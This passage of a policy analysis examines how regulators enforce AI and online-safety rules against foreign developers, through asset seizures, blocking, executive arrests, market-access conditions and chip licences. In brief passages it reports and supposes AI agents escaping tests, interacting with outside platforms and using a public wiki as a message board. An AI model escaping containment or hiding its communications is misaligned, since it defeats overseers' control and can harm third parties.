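In Britain, whether investigators can demand documents held abroad can depend on which company they ask. In *R (KBR Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), fraud investigators had given a notice to an officer of KBR, an American engineering company, while she was in London for a meeting. The notice demanded documents that the company held abroad. The UK Supreme Court ruled for KBR because the statute did not allow investigators to demand such documents from a foreign company with no business of its own in Britain. The AI Act avoids this problem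 because it expressly covers foreign providers, but that doesn't give the Commission a way to compel them abroad.

Companies with a large local business have good reason to fight information demands in the local courts rather than ignore them. In February 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demanded data from Meta, X and TikTok about their content and users' exposure to harmful material. All three have offices in London. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Meta and Tiktok lose High Court battle against Ofcom's regulatory data demands*, reports that the companies mainly argued that Ofcom had bypassed the separate transparency rules in the Online Safety Act, the British law on harmful online content.

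On 30 October the High Court refused to let the challenges proceed. It held that Ofcom's power to gather information served a different purpose from the transparency rules, and that Ofcom did not have to do an impact assessment before sending each notice. It also found that the companies had not shown the demands were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

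If the companies still refuse, Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Their British operations make that threat more credible. An AI regulator could expect similar leverage over OpenAI or Google, which also have offices in London, but the ruling is of little use against a developer that operates entirely from abroad.

### Can victims sue instead?

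If a company has no European assets and is unlikely to pay voluntarily, Kastlová advises data protection authorities to consider referring complainants to the courts to seek compensation themselves. A judgment for compensation avoids the penal rule because it repairs a private loss. It also has a stronger legal basis than an order, because the uniform act covers it.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from testing in California and disables the computers of a German delivery company. The company spends €400,000 on repairs and loses €600,000 in business. If it wins €1 million in a German court, it can ask a California court to enforce the judgment. The AI Office could not ask a California court to enforce a €1 million fine for the same incident.

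The delivery company would have to prove that the developer's agent caused the damage, and the best evidence might be in the developer's own logs. It would also have to show that the German court had authority over the developer. If the developer had neither done business in Germany nor directed the agent there, an American judge might find that it had too little contact with the country. The company could avoid this problem by suing in California, where the developer is based, but it would have to pay for an American lawsuit and might have to rely on American law.

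The EU's 2024 product liability directive makes some of these claims easier. It treats software as a product, and in some circumstances courts can order defendants to disclose evidence or can presume that a defect caused the harm. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim may be able to sue its importer or authorised representative instead. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so the delivery company couldn't use it.

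American law also limits which damages a claimant can collect. A court may treat punitive damages as a penalty, even when they go to a private person. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts generally cannot enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless either the foreign law protected speech at least as strongly as American law does or the defendant would have lost under American law too. A politician who won damages in Europe over a chatbot's false accusation might therefore be unable to collect them in California.

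Even successful lawsuits would cover only part of what AI safety rules regulate. If a developer skips a required test and nothing goes wrong, nobody has a loss to claim for. If a data leak costs a million people €20 each, the total loss is €20 million, but almost nobody will hire an American lawyer to recover €20. A group lawsuit would make such claims more practical, though someone would still have to organise and finance it.

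The prospect of damages can encourage a developer to be careful, but only if it expects victims to identify it, win in court and collect. A developer has less reason to guard against a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because it could never pay the full amount. Damages are also a poor substitute for security requirements. If a developer fails to secure a model's weights and thieves publish them, compensation can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

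## What can a country seize or block on its own territory?

Even without help from courts in the developer's home country, a regulator can act against what the developer owns, earns or relies on in the regulator's own country. The easiest target is money the developer itself keeps there.

### The developer's own money, and what customers owe it

Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) describes how the regulator collects unpaid fines in the UK. Ofcom asks a UK court to confirm that the company owes the fine as a debt, and can then obtain orders that let bailiffs seize and sell the company's UK assets. Ofcom calls this "relatively straightforward" and says the biggest technology companies typically have UK assets. The European Commission's procedure is shorter because, under the EU treaties, a national authority checks only that the Commission's decision is authentic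 before local enforcement begins. Only the EU's Court of Justice can suspend that enforcement.

A bank account is the best asset for a regulator to find, because the bank will normally obey an order to hand over the money and nothing has to be sold. Offices are worth less if the developer rents them. Servers can be valuable, but a regulator could not easily justify selling a copy of a model stored on them after declaring that model unsafe.

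The developer also has time to move its money, because the Commission has to let a company respond to its objections before imposing a fine. A court can freeze assets in the meantime, but English judges, for example, want evidence of a real risk that the debtor will put the assets out of creditors' reach.

If the accounts are empty, the state can turn to the developer's customers. Suppose an insurer in Munich owes an American developer €3 million for last quarter's use of a model. A court or enforcement office can order the insurer to pay the state instead, and the payment cancels its debt to the developer. App stores and card processors are also useful targets because they collect money from users and hold it for days or weeks before passing it on.

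Seizing what customers owe the developer doesn't work for every kind of sale. A subscriber who pays €20 at the start of the month owes nothing. The debt must also belong to the company that the regulator fined. American technology companies often sell to Europeans through an Irish subsidiary, in which case the insurer owes its €3 million to the subsidiary.

### When a subsidiary or a representative has to pay

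Company law normally protects a subsidiary's money from claims against its parent, just as it protected Cape in the asbestos case. European competition law is the main exception. In *Sumal* (2021), a Spanish company sued the Mercedes subsidiary that had sold it two trucks, claiming it had been overcharged. The European Commission had already found that the subsidiary's German parent, Daimler, had taken part in a cartel. The Court of Justice held that a subsidiary can be liable for its parent's infringement if the two form a single economic unit and the subsidiary's own business is connected with the infringement.

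The Commission might try the same reasoning with an AI Act fine. But *Sumal* depends on how competition law defines the business that breaks it, while Article 101 of the AI Act authorises fines on providers without mentioning their subsidiaries. The Commission would have a stronger case if the subsidiary had put the model on the market under its own name, because the subsidiary would then arguably be a provider too. Legislators can avoid the argument by making group companies liable in the statute, as the UK did in the Online Safety Act, which lets Ofcom hold other companies in a provider's group jointly liable in some circumstances.

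The law requires a foreign developer's authorised representative to be in the regulating state, but the representative may not be liable in the developer's place. In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), a data protection case, the High Court in London held that the representative was not liable for the foreign company's acts. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *Article 27 representatives are not liable for the acts of controllers*, the American company World Compliance published a database that included Mr Rondon's personal data, and he sued its GDPR representative, LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK.

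The claimant's best argument came from the GDPR's preamble, which says that a representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the foreign company does not comply. Mrs Justice Collins Rice pointed out that the same passage leaves the foreign company's own liability unaffected. According to Wiggin's *High Court rules that the EU representative of a foreign data controller*, she reasoned that if the legislature had wanted representatives to answer for the companies that appoint them, it would have said so more clearly in the articles. She struck out the claim.

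EDPO's *England and Wales High Court rules that the GDPR Art. 27 Representative* quotes the judge describing the representative's job as "considerably fuller" than that of "a mere postbox". EDPO sells representative services, so it had reason to welcome the ruling. A representative can still be responsible for its own duties, such as keeping records and answering the regulator.

*Rondon* concerned a different law and doesn't bind the EU's courts, but its reasoning fits the AI Act well because Article 54 gives the representative duties of its own without making it pay the provider's fines. Making the representative liable for those fines might be self-defeating. Few firms would accept liability for a possible €600 million fine in return for a few thousand euros a year, and those that did might be unable to pay it.

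### Companies that connect a developer to its users

A state can also put pressure on a foreign developer through companies that have no part in the breach. Internet providers can block a website, app stores can remove an app, payment firms can stop processing subscriptions, and cloud hosts can stop running a model. These companies usually have offices, licences and customers in the regulating state, so they have good reason to obey its courts.

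Each of these measures has gaps. An internet provider can block a chatbot's address, but users can get round this with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Removing an app from a store stops new downloads but leaves the website working. Cutting off payments mainly hurts services that charge a subscription. If a cloud host in Frankfurt switches off the developer's servers there, the developer may be able to serve the same users from Virginia.

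Blocking is a particularly imprecise way to restrict AI models because so many people use them through other companies' products. If a hospital's software sends patients' questions to a model in the United States, blocking the developer's public website will not stop this. Blocking the connection the software uses would stop it, but would also disable the hospital's system without warning.

Authorities need a law that lets them give orders to intermediaries such as internet providers. In the EU, Regulation 2019/1020, a general law on product safety enforcement, covers AI systems and lets national authorities require that access to a website be restricted if they have no other effective way to remove a serious risk. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models apply to the model's provider and do not expressly allow authorities to make an internet provider block a model.

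### Britain's business disruption measures

The Online Safety Act has a more developed system, although Parliament designed it for harmful online content rather than AI safety. Ofcom must ask a court for one of two business disruption measures. A service restriction order makes supporting companies, such as payment firms and advertisers, withdraw from a service. An access restriction order makes internet providers or app stores block it. The court can grant the second order only if the first would not be enough to prevent significant harm to people in the UK.

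Ofcom must prove that the service is still breaking a duty under the Act. Normally it will have investigated already and issued a decision that the company ignored, but it can go to court earlier if the risk of harm is serious enough. The judge must also find the order proportionate. For an interim order, Ofcom must show that a breach is likely and that the danger is too great to wait for the investigation to finish. An interim order takes about as much evidence as a full one, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter that Ofcom's head of online safety sent to a House of Lords committee on 6 October.

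According to the letter, Ofcom cannot obtain a business disruption measure just because a company has not paid its fine. Suppose Ofcom fines a foreign chatbot service £2 million for letting children see pornography. If the company then introduces proper age checks and keeps its British subscribers but ignores the fine, its breach has ended, so Ofcom can no longer ask a court to cut off its payments. The result is the same if the company blocks British users instead.

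Griffiths suggested that Parliament could make an unpaid fine sufficient grounds for these orders, which would help a regulator that had collected only a small fraction of its online safety fines. He also proposed orders against services that have withdrawn from the UK but could easily return, and orders that extend automatically to copies of a blocked site.

The first change would be most useful against a chatbot company that still serves British users, because it has British income to lose. A company that has already shut out British users would lose nothing more from a block unless it wanted to return. The change could also cut people off from a service over its owner's unpaid debt, even though the service now meets the safety rules.

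### X and Starlink in Brazil

The clearest recent example of a state combining several of these methods is Brazil, whose Supreme Court forced the social network X to obey its orders in 2024. On 7 August the court told X to block certain accounts as part of criminal investigations. X did not, and on 16 August the court repeated the order with a higher daily fine, according to the opinion of one of its judges, Zanin (2024). X closed its Brazilian office the next day, saying Justice Alexandre de Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative.

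That left X with millions of Brazilian users but no representative in the country. On 28 August Moraes gave Elon Musk, X's owner, 24 hours to name a new one. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet business of Musk's company SpaceX, to secure payment of X's fines, as Congresso em Foco reported. Starlink had not broken the orders about accounts on X. Moraes treated the two companies as a "de facto economic group" and held them jointly liable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Supreme Court Decision Lifting Blocking of Starlink and X Accounts*.

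On 30 August he ordered internet providers to block X throughout Brazil and threatened to fine people who used a VPN to reach it 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Starlink, itself an internet provider, at first refused to block X but then complied.

On 11 September Moraes ordered the transfer of 18.35 million reais, about $3.3 million, from the frozen accounts to the Brazilian treasury. About 7.3 million reais came from X and 11.1 million, or 60% of the total, from Starlink, which had not committed the original breach. The banks confirmed the transfer the following day, and the court released the accounts. X remained blocked because it still had no legal representative, as Correio Braziliense's *Multas pagas e contas de X e Starlink liberadas* (2024) reported.

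On 18 September a change in X's network arrangements made the site available again to many Brazilians. X said this was inadvertent, but Moraes fined it another 10 million reais and made payment a condition of its return. By then X had begun to comply. It named a representative, blocked the accounts and, on 4 October, told the court that it had paid 28.6 million reais in fines. That total probably includes the earlier transfer and the new fine, since it is close to their sum. JURIST's *Brazil supreme court rules fine must reach correct account to lift X* (2024) reports that the money had gone to the wrong bank account and that the court made X wait until it reached the right one. X came back on 8 October, more than five weeks after it was blocked.

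Brazil thus collected a fine from an unwilling foreign-owned company and changed its behavior. The order of events suggests that the block mattered more than the seizure. X was still refusing to appoint a representative when the court took the money, and it gave in when that was the only way to get its Brazilian users back. But the court used both methods within two weeks of each other, along with pressure on Starlink, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

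The block harmed people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Senator Sergio Moro said at a hearing that 22 million Brazilian users had lost access (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). SpaceX shareholders with no stake in X also bore part of the cost of X's fines. Most legal systems would require more than a common controlling owner before making one company pay another's fines. The reasoning would be even harder to apply to a company like Microsoft, which owns a large part of OpenAI but does not control it.

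### Google in Russia

Russia took much more money from Google than Brazil took from X, but got less in return. The dispute began in July 2020, when Google closed the YouTube channel of Tsargrad, a Russian media company whose majority owner, Konstantin Malofeyev, was under American sanctions. Tsargrad sued in Moscow, although its contracts required disputes to be heard in the English courts. The Moscow court took the case under a 2020 law that gives Russian commercial courts exclusive jurisdiction over disputes involving people under foreign sanctions.

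In April 2021 the court ordered Google to restore Tsargrad's account or pay a daily penalty. The penalty started at 100,000 roubles a day, about £880, and the daily rate doubled every week, according to the English High Court judgment in *Google LLC & Anor v NAO Tsargard Media & Ors* (Henshaw, 2025). At that pace the total would pass a billion roubles in the eleventh week, and after a year the daily rate would be more than 200 quintillion roubles. An appeal court capped the total for the first nine months at one billion roubles but let the penalty grow without limit afterwards. Two other Russian media companies won similar penalties. By May 2024 the liquidator of Google's Russian subsidiary put some of these penalties at £1.85 octillion, trillions of times the output of the world economy.

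Nobody could collect such a sum, but Russian bailiffs could collect what was in Moscow. In March 2022 they ordered the bank of Google's Russian subsidiary to hand over the subsidiary's money. They took more than £51 million, according to Google's solicitor, although at most £6.4 million was due to Tsargrad at the time. The subsidiary had no contract with Tsargrad and, according to Google, no power to restore a YouTube account. The seizure left the subsidiary insolvent. Meyer (2022) reported that May, in *Google just declared bankruptcy in Russia*, that Google said it would keep its free services running there.

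The Russian courts did get some compliance from Google, which temporarily reinstated Tsargrad's account and let people in Russia see the channel. It closed the account again in September 2023, citing EU sanctions among its reasons. By then Russia had little left to threaten, because Google's subsidiary there was bankrupt and Google had paused most of its commercial business in the country over the invasion of Ukraine, just before the bailiffs acted.

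From late 2023, the media companies took steps to enforce their judgments against Google in nine other countries: Algeria, Egypt, Hungary, Kyrgyzstan, Serbia, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and Vietnam. Courts in Hungary, Spain and Kyrgyzstan dismissed claims in 2024, though the claimant could appeal or try again. In Turkey, Tsargrad tried to serve its papers on Google's Turkish subsidiary as a representative of the group, but the court provisionally held that the subsidiary was a separate legal person and that Tsargrad had to serve the foreign companies abroad.

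Google then asked the English High Court to stop the claimants. The court granted temporary injunctions in August 2024, and the three media companies then agreed to pause their cases in five countries. Mr Justice Henshaw made the injunctions final in January 2025. An English judge can't tell a Turkish court what to do, so the injunctions order the companies not to enforce their judgments anywhere outside Russia. The judge described the amounts as "extravagant, indeed other-worldly, sums of money of a penal nature", according to WorldECR's *Google wins UK ban on Russian media's overseas enforcement drive* (2025). Monckton Chambers' *Google LLC Plaintiff v NAO Tsargrad Media, et al Defendants* (2025) reports that a federal court in California also issued a preliminary injunction against Tsargrad in 2025.

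The English injunctions enforced contracts that required the media companies to bring their disputes to England or to arbitration in London. A regulator that fines an AI developer has made no such agreement, so the developer could seldom use the same defence against it.

The injunctions also named only the three media companies, not the subsidiary's liquidator, who has had more success. In December 2025 he obtained a temporary freeze on about €110 million of Google assets in France, according to Reuters' *Google faces $129 million French asset freeze after Russian ruling, documents show* (2025). The assets were shares in Google France owned by another Google company. Noerr's *Enforcement of Russian judgments poses threat to Western companies* (2025) explains that he was seeking dividends, not the penalties. The Russian subsidiary had paid those dividends in 2021, when, in a Russian court's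 view, it was already close to insolvency. The news site The Insider also reports protective measures in Belgium and legal claims in more than ten countries.

On 25 November 2026, a French bailiff served a second provisional seizure on Google France, this time for €1.9 billion. The liquidator of Google's Russian subsidiary wants part of the advertising revenue that went to Google Ireland, according to *Google Russie fait saisir 1,9 milliard d'euros chez Google France* (Belfiore, 2026). *Франция арестовала активы Google на 1,9 млрд евро по иску российской компании* (CNews, 2026) reports his claim that the subsidiary passed on 80% of its income from 2009 and at least 97% from 2018. The seizures only freeze the assets while the French courts consider the claims.

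A claim to recover a bankrupt company's money looks like ordinary private law, so foreign courts may be more willing to enforce it than a penalty. The French courts may still ask who would benefit. The Russian state news agency TASS puts the creditors' claims at more than 19 billion roubles, and Tsargrad has tried to register its penalty among them. Google's solicitor told the English court that the liquidator used the same law firm as Tsargrad. If the French courts conclude that the money would mostly pay the penalties, they could refuse the claim, as the English judges refused the Danish liquidator who was really collecting tax.

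Russia's dispute with Google shows that a state can take everything a foreign company leaves within its reach and still not control the company. Google lost its Russian subsidiary and more than £51 million, and spent years in lawsuits. In October 2024, claims in the subsidiary's bankruptcy also extended to its former employees. This gives foreign developers a reason to keep little money and few staff in countries whose courts they don't trust, which would leave regulators there with less to seize.

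### Arresting executives who travel

A developer can keep its money out of a country more easily than it can keep its executives out. On 24 August 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the Dubai-based messaging service Telegram, when his private jet landed near Paris. France could arrest him because he had entered its territory, which is also why Turkey could arrest Lieutenant Demons of the Lotus.

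Four days later, investigating judges placed him under formal investigation. The suspected offences included complicity in running a platform that let organised criminals do business, which carries up to ten years in prison, and refusing to give the authorities information they needed for lawful interceptions. The judges released him on €5 million bail, but he had to stay in France and report to the police twice a week.

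In September 2024 Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Its earlier policy had mentioned only terrorism suspects. The timing suggests that Durov's arrest had an effect, though he said that little had changed and that Telegram had been able to disclose such data in most countries since 2018.

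The judges let Durov travel to Dubai in March 2025 and had lifted his remaining travel restrictions by November. The investigation was still open, and he denied wrongdoing. France had therefore put great pressure on the head of a foreign company for more than a year without having to prove its case at trial. That makes arrest effective but easy to abuse, and a government that used it lightly could expect other countries to do the same to executives of its own companies.

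The Durov case is an imperfect precedent for foreign AI developers. Durov had been a French citizen since 2021, which gave him a closer tie to the country than most American executives have. The accusations also concerned serious crimes. A company that refuses the Commission access to a model breaks the AI Act, but the Act punishes this with fines on the company, so no one could arrest its chief executive for the refusal alone.

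Legislators can make certain refusals to comply a crime. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering an information request, and that person can be prosecuted if the company commits an offence in its response. A criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, and its managers also relies on executives travelling. The threat is weak against someone willing to stay in their home country. To try them, the regulating state would need the home state to extradite them, and countries usually extradite only for conduct that is also a crime under their own law.

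### What two developers would lose by refusing

A state's asset-based leverage depends on how much the developer has to lose there. In a hypothetical case, a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and makes €600 million a year in profit on €1.5 billion of EU sales. It refuses to let the Commission evaluate a model, and the Commission imposes the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover. The fine is €600 million, equal to one year of the developer's EU profit.

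Suppose the developer has €100 million in European bank accounts. Its business customers buy €900 million a year and pay two months in arrears, so they owe it €150 million at any time. Consumers spend another €600 million a year through app stores and payment firms, which hold the money for a month, so they have €50 million at any time. If all of this belongs to the developer itself and not to a subsidiary, the authorities can seize €300 million immediately. They can then take new payments as they fall due, at €125 million a month, and collect the rest of the fine in under three months. The authorities can therefore collect the fine from a developer that keeps selling in Europe, even if it refuses to pay.

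The developer could leave instead. If complying with the Act cost €40 million a year, paying the fine and then complying for *t* years would cost 600 + 40*t* million euros. Leaving would cost the €300 million that the authorities have seized plus €600 million a year in lost profit, or 300 + 600*t*. The two are equal when *t* is about 0.54, so leaving becomes more expensive after about six and a half months. If the developer had moved all its money out beforehand, leaving would cost 600*t* and become more expensive after about thirteen months. Leaving would therefore save money only if the developer expected to lose its European business soon anyway.

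Complying from the start would have cost €40 million a year, far less than either. The developer may also lose more by leaving than the 40% margin suggests. If that margin deducts a share of the model's training cost, the developer would still have to pay that share after it left.

The calculation also limits what the EU can demand. If a rule forced the developer to delay every new model worldwide and cost it €800 million a year in profit, leaving Europe would be cheaper than complying, however large the fine. Rules that a developer can follow for Europe alone are unlikely to cost that much, but some safety duties affect the whole company.

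A second developer has a yearly turnover of €50 million and no income, customers or property in the EU. It trains a model large enough for the Act's systemic risk category and publishes the weights for anyone to download. Its maximum fine is the fixed €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover. This example assumes that compliance would cost it €2 million a year.

| | Developer with EU customers | Open-weights developer |
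|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €600 million | €15 million |
| Fine as a share of turnover | 3% | 30% |
| Money within the EU's reach | €300 million, then €125 million a month | None |
| Yearly profit lost by leaving the EU | €600 million | None |
| Yearly cost of compliance | €40 million | €2 million |

The small developer saves €2 million a year by ignoring the Act, even though it faces a fine ten times as heavy relative to its size. It can do this because the authorities have nothing to seize and no sales to stop. They could ask a platform with European offices to take the weights down, but other sites could still offer copies. They would have more success enforcing the Act against European companies that build products on the model, since those companies have their own duties under it and property the authorities can seize.

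The fine could still matter if the developer's plans changed. Suppose it sees a one-in-five chance that it will want European customers within a few years, and expects it would then have to pay the full €15 million. The expected cost of the fine is €3 million, as much as eighteen months of compliance would cost. A larger company thinking of buying the developer would make a similar calculation, particularly if the buyer already did business in Europe.

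## What can licences and conditions on market access make a foreign developer do?

A state that sets a condition on market access can keep a foreign developer out until the developer complies, so it does not need to go through a foreign court or seize the developer's assets. The condition is effective only as long as the developer wants to enter that market.

Such a condition can give a regulator influence over work done in another country. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, inspects factories in India and China that make medicines for American patients. The FDA can't force a factory's owner to admit its inspectors, but if the owner refuses, it can stop the factory's products at the American border. An AI regulator could likewise stop a foreign developer from selling a model in its country until outsiders have tested it, even if the model and the engineers are all in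 California.

### Permission before release, or removal afterwards

Under a licensing system, the developer has to supply the evidence before it can sell anything, and it loses sales during any delay. If the regulator can only remove products already on sale, the developer can sell from the first day, and the regulator has to build its case while sales continue.

China's rules come close to licensing. Before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said Apple had chosen Alibaba's AI for iPhones sold in China. Chinese regulators already supervised Alibaba, so they did not have to compel an American developer to do anything.

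The EU does not license general-purpose models. A provider must prepare its documentation and notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, but it can release the model without waiting for approval.

### How the Commission can have a model removed

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The AI Office can then demand information and evaluate the model.

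Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to meet its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation. It may ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article does not expressly require an evaluation before a recall, though it allows any of these measures only "where necessary and appropriate".

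Restricting a model could mean selling it only to vetted customers. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means stopping further supply, and recalling it means getting back or disabling what customers already have. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, withdrawal and recall have much the same effect, because the developer can cut off every European customer at once.

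The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it asks for any measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that would reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The provider also has procedural rights from the EU's general product safety rules, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Those rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. The provider can then challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

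The Commission can move faster in an emergency. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out its procedures, allows interim measures if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These can include keeping a model off the market if it appears at first sight that the provider has broken the Act. A developer might challenge this power, because Article 93 does not mention interim measures. The regulation rests on provisions that let the Commission settle the details of evaluations and fining proceedings, and these arguably do not extend to banning a model.

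More seriously, Article 93 only lets the European Commission "request" a measure. If the provider refuses, the Commission can't shut off the model itself, but Article 101 provides for a fine, with the same ceiling as for other breaches. A recall request is therefore no easier to enforce than a fine against a developer with no money in Europe. It is much stronger against a developer with business customers there, since a bank or hospital would be reluctant to keep paying for a model that the Commission wanted off the market.

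On 11 September 2026 the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, answering a journalist's question about OpenAI's escaped agents, said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and advises European software developers to make it easy to switch to another model. That advice suggests a reason the Commission will hold back, since if thousands of European products depend on a model, recalling it disrupts all of them.

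A developer can also easily replace a model. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says a provider can say it has shut down the model in question and is using a different one. He thinks regulators should clarify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed its safety problems. Such a demand would address how the company works, so the company could not escape it by releasing a new version.

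The Commission has not yet taken such a step against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

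### When people have already downloaded the model

None of this works well once a developer has published a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about two and a quarter hours. A developer normally has at least ten working days to respond to the Commission. By the time a recall takes effect, copies may be on computers worldwide, and the developer has no way to disable them.

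Withdrawal would still reduce the number of users, but mostly among people who care about staying within the law. The developer can take down the official copy and stop offering newer versions in Europe. Cloud companies with European offices would probably stop hosting the model, and businesses would hesitate to build on it. But someone who wants to use the model to break into computers will keep their copy.

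A condition on an open model therefore has to apply before publication. The duty to notify the Commission of a very large model could give it some warning, and an interim measure could in principle stop the release. But a foreign developer with no European business could publish anyway.

### How the EU got access to Mythos

The longest-running test of whether Europe can make a foreign developer cooperate concerned Anthropic's Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. European officials wanted their cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to have the model so the agency could look for such weaknesses first.

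Anthropic was slow to agree. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, it turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because of the short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering the EU access to its own new model. Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would "ensure" that it got access to Mythos if it needed it.

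In late May Commission officials arranged to visit Anthropic in San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the company had decided to offer ENISA a place in Project Glasswing, its programme for letting selected organisations test the model before a wider release. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source close to the talks as saying that the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements.

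ENISA did not get access until September. Regnier confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026), but it still could not use the newer version 5.1 (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI*, 2026). The American export order of 12 June caused some of the delay, because Anthropic needed a licence to share the model with any foreign body while the order was in force.

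The Commission's new powers may have helped. Anthropic made its offer two months before they began and delivered about five weeks after. But the company also had other reasons to agree, since it sells to European customers, its main rival had already opened its models to ENISA, and the programme existed to help defenders. ENISA also wanted Mythos as a tool for cyber defence, a smaller request than an AI Office inspection that could end in a fine. The episode shows that a developer with European customers will negotiate, but it is weak evidence that one would hand over a model it badly wanted to keep private.

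OpenAI's record of reporting incidents is just as ambiguous. Soares writes that Brussels has admitted OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its agents got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a platform for sharing software. The company did file a report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board. According to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had this report but would not say when it had arrived. If OpenAI filed it after the Commission's powers took effect, the threat of a fine may explain why the company reported the wiki incident but not the RubyGems one. Publicity may also explain it, because OpenAI had publicly confirmed the wiki incident by the time the Commission said it had the report.

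### Companies that delayed a product or dropped it

A developer that dislikes a condition can also keep its product out of the market. In May 2023 Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in 180 countries and territories but left out the EU. The Irish Data Protection Commission said in June that Google had not given it enough information. Bard launched in the EU in July, after Google had made its use of data more transparent, given users more control and promised the regulator a report three months later. Because Google wanted to launch, the regulator obtained these concessions without imposing a fine.

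In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, and argued that the law's demands could compromise users' security. The main features reached European iPhones in spring 2025 with the law still in force, so Apple had evidently decided it could accept the law's demands, at least for those features.

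In 2024 Meta refused to license the Llama models that could process images to people and companies based in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The ban did not cover people using a finished product, so a start-up in Lyon could not build an app on the models, but people there could still use an American app built on them.

Google and Meta responded differently to a 2023 Canadian law that required large platforms to pay news publishers whose work they carried. Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, while Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. News was evidently worth less to Meta than the payments, so publishers received no payments from it under the law, even though Meta kept earning money from Canadian advertising.

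In all of these cases the company kept its business in the market and gave up or postponed a product. A regulator that threatens to close a market should therefore compare the cost of its condition with the value of the particular product, which may be far less than that of the whole market. It should also be sceptical about the reasons companies give, because a company that isn't ready to launch, or that wants a law repealed, has an incentive to blame the law for a delay.

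An AI safety regulator has not necessarily succeeded when a developer withholds a product. If a developer keeps a dangerous model out of Europe, Europeans can't easily misuse it, but someone in another country can still use it to attack a European hospital. Without a sale in Europe, the Commission also loses its entitlement to ask how the model works.

### Licences for chips and computing power

A state that controls something developers need can impose conditions even on companies that sell nothing there. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones. The United States claims authority over those chips wherever they are, and it can require a licence before a company supplies them abroad.

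Chinese developers had got around the limits on chip exports to China by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

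Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents Nvidia chips to a laboratory in Beijing. The laboratory has no customers, staff or money in the United States, so an American fine would have no effect on it. But the data centre's owner wants more chips and so has good reason to obey American rules. It stops renting to the laboratory or applies for a licence. The laboratory then has to accept whatever terms the US government sets, or train its models on other hardware.

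The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The estimate is a forecast from unnamed sources, but even half that delay would matter more to a developer than most fines.

The United States uses these licences to slow a rival, and the rule does not require Chinese developers to make their models safer. Licences could serve that purpose if their terms were different. A rule the Biden administration published in January 2025 would have given American and allied data centre operators a general permission if they met security standards and kept at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and closely allied countries. The Trump administration abandoned it that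 May, before companies had to comply. A future licence could similarly require operators to rent large amounts of computing power only to developers that let outsiders test their models.

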